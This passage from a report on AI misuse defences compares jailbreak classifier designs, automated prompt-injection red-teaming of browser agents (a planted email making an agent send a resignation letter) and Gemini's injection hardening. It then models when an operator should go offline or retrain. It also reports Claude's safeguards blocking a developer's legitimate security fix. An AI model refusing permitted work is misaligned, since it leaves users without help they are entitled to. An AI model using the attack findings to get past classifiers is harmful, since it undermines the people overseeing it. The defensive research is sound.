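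To reduce computing, the company put a lighter first stage in front of the full classifier. In the final version, this stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block. A false alarm by the probe uses some extra computing but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal, so the company can set the probe's threshold low.

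The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing needed, compared with the first design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries sent | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
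| Combined classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final version needs less computing. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The evidence on security is weaker, despite more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version. At the rate found for the two-stage design without a probe, 198,000 queries would yield 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the first design's rate, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. Both percentages assume that queries are independent. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and bounties changed between tests.

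Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version, but this result depends partly on who tested it. Bounty hunters also found none in the two-stage design without a probe, while Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the bounty programme found some in that design with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the 2025 version to 0.05% with the new one. But the first design in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall seems to come from something other than the new architecture. The 0.05% figure is fairly reliable, because the researchers ran the final version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything.

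A probe's scores also shift when the model changes, as in the study of frozen probes described earlier. The company should therefore at least recheck the threshold at every model update, and it may have to train a new probe.

### Training agents to ignore planted instructions

Companies can look for prompt injection attacks themselves instead of waiting for users to find them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company does this for the agent in its web browser, Atlas. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to act as the attacker. Before settling on an attack, this model can try it in a simulation and see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had only asked for an out-of-office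 reply.

When the automated attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent, concentrating on the attacks that currently work, and adjusts its monitoring and other safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users an agent retrained in this way. The automated attacker found some attacks that OpenAI's human testers had missed. It has the same role as O, the stand-in for the attacker in the retraining algorithm described earlier. OpenAI doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after retraining, so readers can't tell how much the agent improved.

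In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three automated attack methods to try to make Google's Gemini send out private data, such as a passport number. At least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting against Gemini 2.0 without defences, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to prepare.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on many successful attacks, pairing them with responses that ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked. The training included attacks through an email tool but not a calendar tool. The table shows how often each method succeeded when the attacker searched for new attacks against each model.

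| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| B | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| C | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, with no noticeable loss in the model's general abilities. On the unfamiliar calendar tool, the training helped against methods B and C but hardly at all against A. The training included attacks from all three methods, so the table can't show how well the model would resist a fourth method.

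Before these tests, Shi and colleagues had tried 1,799 attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The researchers acknowledge that stopping there would have led them to overestimate the new model's resistance.

Critics make the same point about published defences in general, which often do well against a fixed set of attacks but fail against attackers who adapt. The laboratories largely agree. Shi and colleagues recommend testing every defence against adaptive attacks and using several layers of protection. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Both companies aim to make attacks more difficult and expensive.

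One of Google's own results supports using layers of defence, though retraining contributed little in this test. Google placed a simple warning after the untrusted text, instructing the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this cut method A's success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. On the retrained Gemini 2.5, it cut the figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the warning, and retraining took off another 4.6 points. But the same warning can hinder users who want the agent to share their details, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would be less effective against more complicated attacks.

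### A guard that learns from its failures

In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that can adapt to jailbreaks while handling them. The work is academic, and no company is known to use the system. A small classifier first sorts requests into safe and unsafe. A guard model then replaces each unsafe request with a summary of it, a list of its risks and an explanation of what the main model should refuse. Another model scores the main model's answer for safety. If the score is too low, the guard model tries again, taking its recent failures into account.

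The system also saves these attempts, and the researchers retrain the guard on pairs of better and worse ones. Training required only 80 harmful requests, disguised by two attack methods, and 160 harmless ones.

The researchers then tested EvoDefense on four openly available models against a program that adapts its jailbreaks over up to 20 rounds. The program succeeded on 31% to 45% of harmful requests without a defence and 6% to 11% with EvoDefense. The average number of rounds it used rose from 6–9 to 15–17. The main models remained almost as useful. Judges preferred one model's answers to those of an older model 78.0% of the time with the defence, compared with 79.8% without it.

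These results are stronger evidence than a test on fixed attacks, but the program that generated the attacks had also produced some of the guard's training examples. The guard's training stopped before the tests began, so it could revise an answer after a failure but couldn't apply what it had learned to later requests. EvoDefense also had less room to improve a model that was already well protected. Against fixed attacks by the same program, it cut the success rate on Claude 4.5 Haiku only from 4.1% to 2.2%.

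### Bounties, bans and suspended services

Bug bounties encourage people to report jailbreaks to companies instead of selling or publishing them. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties during the prototype test and $55,000 after the public test.

However, bounty hunters aim at whatever the rules reward. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, for example with long answers that earned points without being very useful. The bounty also paid for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

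Banning users who repeatedly set off a classifier makes up for some of its errors, much as a login lockout limits password guessing. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts with a certain jailbreak, a user who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Banning the user after five attempts cuts that chance to about 5%, unless they open more accounts.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy, because many businesses don't want an AI company to keep copies of their data. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these businesses, which combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Such a system can detect misuse, but if the company keeps no copy of a new jailbreak, it has less data for retraining its classifiers.

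Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were defended both passively and actively in 2026, after a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that the models had returned and that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". Nobody could use the jailbreak on the models while they were unavailable, but making it unreliable after their return required a change to the classifier. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks altered versions.

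It is hard to establish how quickly companies normally fix a jailbreak. Anthropic and OpenAI both stress the value of responding quickly, but neither commits to a deadline in its account of these defences. A report in the Greek technology outlet iGuRu.gr, *Anthropic* (2026), suggests that some fixes take months. In July 2026, a security researcher and colleagues from the computer security centre SEI CERT described several ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots. According to the report, the researcher said in December that one of these methods still worked and that the company wasn't answering emails. This is the researcher's account, not Anthropic's.

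When a company tightens its classifiers, legitimate users are refused more often, and some are affected more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. Security work has a similar problem, since someone fixing a flaw and someone exploiting it may start by asking the same question. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software developer complains that Claude found a security flaw in the developer's own product, but the safeguards then stopped it from making a one-line repair. Anthropic offers exemptions for such work, but the developer objects to waiting several working days, showing an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention. The developer also points out that criminals can use models that have no safeguards.

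## How should a defender choose between going offline and retraining?

An operator who discovers an evasion may need both to go offline and to retrain, because going offline limits the harm while engineers prepare a new rule, and retraining limits it afterwards. A simple cost model can show when each is worthwhile.

### A cost model

Suppose the operator has just discovered that attackers are getting past the classifier. The values below are invented. Costs can be measured in pounds or in minutes of somebody's time, as long as they all use the same unit.

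| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Evasions per hour | 200 |
| h | Harm per evasion | 5 units |
| s | Share of that harm that an outage prevents | 1 (all of it) |
| c | Cost of an hour's outage | 400 units |
| R | Hours needed to retrain | 6 |
| k | Share of attacks that the new rule catches | 0.8 |
| f | Cost per hour of the new rule's extra false positives | 100 units |
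| T | Hours that the new rule stays in use | 100 |

If the operator does nothing, the attacks cause e · h = 1,000 units of harm an hour. An hour offline causes (1 − s) · e · h + c units of harm, which is 400 here. An hour under the new rule causes (1 − k) · e · h + f units, or 300.

| Response | First 6 hours | Next 100 hours | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6,000 | 100,000 | 106,000 |
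| Go offline without retraining | 2,400 | 100,000 | 102,400 |
| Retrain while online | 6,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| Retrain while offline | 2,400 | 30,000 | 32,400 |

Retraining offline instead of online saves

(s · e · h − c) · R = (1,000 − 400) · 6 = 3,600 units

Going offline while retraining is therefore worthwhile only if s · e · h is greater than c, meaning that the outage prevents more harm per hour than it causes. The retraining time affects the size of the outage's net benefit or loss, but not which of the two it is. Retraining itself saves (k · e · h − f) · T, or 70,000 units, minus the cost of engineers and computers.

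Without retraining, the harm returns to 1,000 units an hour as soon as the service resumes. The outage saves 3,600 units only if attackers abandon the attacks they would have made in those six hours. If they launch them afterwards, the outage has only postponed that harm and added 2,400 units of its own. Retraining without an outage lets attackers do 6,000 units of harm over the six hours.

If an outage prevents nothing, s is zero and six hours offline waste 2,400 units. For a fail-open spam filter, s is negative. In the earlier mail example, 100 evasive messages an hour were getting through, and a shutdown let in another 3,960 spam messages an hour. If every spam message does equal harm, s is −3,960/100, or −39.6. When s is zero or less, no outage is worthwhile, however short it is or however little disruption it causes.

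### How sure does the operator need to be?

The rule so far assumes that the attack is real. *Cost Models*, part of a 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions, uses a similar rule but allows for errors. A defender should respond only if the damage would be at least as great as the cost of responding, and otherwise just log the attack. The calculation includes damage done before the response begins and a penalty for false alarms, because the response may cut off a legitimate user.

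If the attack is real with probability p, an outage is worthwhile on average only if p · s · e · h is greater than c. In the example, the operator should go offline only if p is above 0.4.

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, modelled a company network whose defender sees only counts of alerts and login attempts. The defender can only block all outside access, which stops both the intrusion and the service. They proved that the best policy in this model is a threshold of this kind, where the defender blocks access once the probability of an intrusion reaches a certain level.

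Hammar and Stadler measured alerts on an imitation network with 31 components, then used the measurements to train a defender in simulation. A defender that blocked access at the first alert acted too early in 80% of runs. The trained defender usually waited for about 130 alerts and did almost as well as if it had known when the intrusion began. It was more likely to block access too early when the attacker was stealthy.

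The attackers in these simulations followed a fixed script, and an intrusion had a 20% chance of starting in each 30-second step. Real intrusions are much rarer, so the same number of alerts would be weaker evidence of an attack. An operator who copied the figure of 130 would probably shut down far too often.

### When the fix takes weeks

Six hours may be optimistic. Organisations can be slow to install software patches even when a fix already exists, although patching is a different task from retraining a classifier. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. According to CyberScoop, their median time to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. They fully fixed only 26% of the critical ones, down from 38%. IT Brew's *By the numbers* adds that the median number of such flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16,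 while Verizon warned that AI was helping attackers exploit known flaws within hours.

If the hourly cost is constant, the model justifies a 43-day outage as easily as a six-hour one. In practice, customers leave and work piles up, so each hour offline tends to cost more than the last. If the cost in the example started at 400 units an hour and rose by ten units every hour, it would reach 1,000 after 60 hours. The operator should then go back online even without a fix, or find a cheaper way to limit the harm.

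The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* from NIST, the US standards agency, also explains that containing an attack, for example by shutting down a system, gives responders time to develop a remedy. Its criteria for choosing a response include the potential damage, the availability of the service, how effective the response is and how long it will last, all of which have counterparts in the model. The guide also lists the need to preserve evidence, which the model omits but which matters for a classifier because an outage stops new attacks from arriving, and the operator could have retrained on them.

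In 2024, the US government both disconnected and fixed Ivanti's remote-access products, which attackers were exploiting. Some attackers had found ways round earlier countermeasures, according to *Supplemental Direction V1*, an order from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA gave federal agencies 48 hours to disconnect the products, a step that SecurityWeek's *CISA Sets 48-Hour Deadline for Removal of Insecure Ivanti Products* (2024) called unprecedented. Agencies could reconnect the products only after patching them and clearing any intruders from their networks, according to TechRadar's *US government tells federal agencies they have 48 hours to get rid*.

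Attacks on two British retailers in April 2025 give a rough idea of how much damage an early shutdown can prevent. Hackers who claimed to have attacked both Co-op and Marks & Spencer (M&S) complained that Co-op had taken its systems offline before they could encrypt them and lock staff out. *UK Supermarket Avoided Ransomware Because ‘They Yanked Their Own Plug,’ Hackers Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that this was thought to be why Co-op was recovering faster. M&S expected to lose about £300 million in profit and more than three months of normal online trading (Tuncdogan, 2025, *How M&S responds to its cyber-attack could have a serious impact*).

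Computer Weekly's *Co-op declares cyber attack damage cost it £206m* reports that Co-op still had heavy costs and that its shelves stayed empty for weeks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the companies' businesses differ and the two sums may not cover the same losses.

### Responses short of a full shutdown

The same rule applies to partial responses, each of which has its own s and c. The best partial response has the largest s · e · h − c, and it may not be the one that prevents the most harm.

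**Shutting off one feature or account.** Suppose 90% of the evasions arrive through an upload page, and closing it loses 100 units an hour. The net benefit is 900 − 100 = 800 units an hour, compared with 600 for a full shutdown. Hammar and Stadler's later paper, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), gives the defender several such options. The defender can cancel users' access certificates to recover stolen accounts, and blocks everyone only as a last resort.

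Closing one feature blocks its legitimate users and doesn't stop attackers who move to another. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that responders who don't check other possible targets may let an attack continue there indefinitely.

**A temporarily stricter threshold** produces more false positives. If it stops half the evasions but blocks 50 more legitimate inputs an hour, at a loss of four units each, it prevents 500 units of loss an hour and adds 200, a net reduction of 300. The defender in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022) can similarly drop only the traffic that sets off alerts of a certain priority. It starts with the action that causes the least loss and cuts off all outside access last.

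A stricter threshold should have an end date, or it may keep blocking legitimate inputs after the new rule has made it unnecessary. NIST suggests classifying measures by how long they will last, for example as emergency workarounds that staff must remove within hours or temporary ones they must remove within two weeks.

Most evidence for such graded responses comes from models. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, notes that researchers had tested provably optimal response systems only in theory or simulation. Hammar's own tests used working copies of networks, which are more realistic than simulations but are still not live services.

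Human reviewers can check only a limited number of inputs, and each check takes time. If they check 500 suspicious inputs an hour at half a unit each, review uses 250 units an hour. If they catch 120 of the 200 evasions and each catch saves 5 units, they save 600 units, for a net saving of 350 units an hour.

Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, worked out how to divide this limited attention. If an undetected action would earn the attacker r, the operator should inspect it with probability

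1 − V/r

or not at all if r is less than V. The operator sets V as low as the limit on false alarms allows. If V is 20, reviewers should inspect 80% of the inputs that could earn an attacker 100, half of those that could earn 40, and none of those that could earn 20 or less. As in the earlier app-store example, this caps what an attacker can expect, here at 20.

This formula requires the operator to see exactly what the attacker did. For cases where the attacker's activity is mixed with an ordinary user's, Petrova and colleagues train a neural network to choose what to inspect. They tested it on attackers who smuggle data out of a network inside requests for web addresses. An attacker who knew the detector could send data past the best conventional detector 50% faster than past the neural network.

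The operator can keep the classifier running but delay its verdicts for everyone. Like a shutdown, this only slows an attacker's search, and the time added depends on how the attacker searches. The plain binary search in the earlier example takes five steps of up to 200 queries, and the attacker can send all the queries in a step at once, so a one-day delay adds about five days. An attacker who needs each answer before choosing the next query would lose a day on every query.

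**Returning to an older model** is useful when the latest update has caused the problem, for instance through poisoning or a surge in false positives. It can be quick. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) notes that an operator can restore a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, from a clean copy in a couple of minutes. But an older classifier also brings back its old blind spots, so the operator should test it on the stored evasions before switching back.

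### Attackers who time their moves

In the cost model, attacks arrive at a steady rate, but real attackers can choose when to strike. If an outage costs a shop 1,500 units an hour on its busiest day instead of the usual 400, going offline is no longer worth the cost, and an attacker has good reason to strike that day.

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, studied the timing of resets in a game between an attacker and a defender. Either player can take control of a resource, such as a password or a computer, by paying for a move at any time. Neither finds out who has control without making a move. Each wants to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while spending little on moves.

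A predictable schedule can fail completely. If the defender resets a computer every Monday at noon and the attacker learns this, the attacker can break in just after noon and keep control for almost the whole week. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend changing passwords at random intervals instead of fixed ones such as 90 days. The same applies to a classifier that gets a new rule every Monday, since an attacker with a new evasion can save it until just after the update.

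Resetting a computer often enough can make attacks unprofitable even if the schedule is fixed. Suppose breaking in costs the attacker as much as ten hours of control is worth. If the defender resets more often than every ten hours, even an attacker who strikes immediately after each reset loses money. An attacker who doesn't know the timing holds the computer for only half the interval on average, so resetting slightly more often than every 20 hours is enough.

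The defender gains from this only if resets have a low cost. Bowers and colleagues report scores for a defender who resets at random times against an attacker who learns when the last reset happened. The score is the share of time the defender is in control minus the cost of the defender's moves. It was 0.13 when both sides' moves cost the same and 0.75 when the attacker's moves cost four times as much as the defender's.

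*BG-FlipIn* (2025) still uses regularly spaced moves as its basic model, because they resemble routine security checks. For classifiers, Xu and colleagues left open whether a defender should retrain hourly or daily. FlipIt doesn't settle this, because a move in the game always restores full control, whereas a retrained classifier may still miss some attacks. An attacker with several evasions in reserve can also switch to the next with almost no effort, so frequent retraining won't necessarily make the attacks unprofitable.

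### Unknown rates and very large harms

An operator rarely knows e, since many evasions go unnoticed. Suppose users report 20 evasions an hour. If they report half of all evasions, the true number is 40 and the harm is 200 units an hour. If they report 5%, the true number is 400 and the harm is 2,000. An outage that causes 400 units of harm an hour would do more harm than the evasions in the first case and less in the second. Checking a random sample of accepted inputs narrows the range and may be worth doing before a disruptive shutdown.

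The attack may also be well advanced before anybody notices. In evidence to the UK Parliament, M&S said that by the time attackers reveal themselves, "your systems are already compromised". When deciding whether to go offline, the operator should count only the harm still to come, because an outage cannot undo earlier harm.

The value of h depends on whose losses the operator counts. A company that ignores harm to outsiders will stay online too long, since it bears all the losses from an outage but only some of the losses from the attacks.

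Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose that each hour online carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an evasion that does a million units of harm. The average is 100 units an hour, so the rule advises against an outage that does 400 units of harm an hour. But over a year online, the chance of at least one such evasion is 58%. If such an evasion would kill people or bankrupt the company, the operator should set a maximum acceptable probability and go offline whenever the risk exceeds it.

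When a resource is so valuable that even a brief loss of control is unacceptable, Bowers and colleagues similarly advise resetting it often enough to make attackers give up. This works only on attackers who care how much money or effort they spend. The operator should also decide in advance which alarms justify an immediate shutdown. NIST points out that such decisions are much easier with a strategy already in place.
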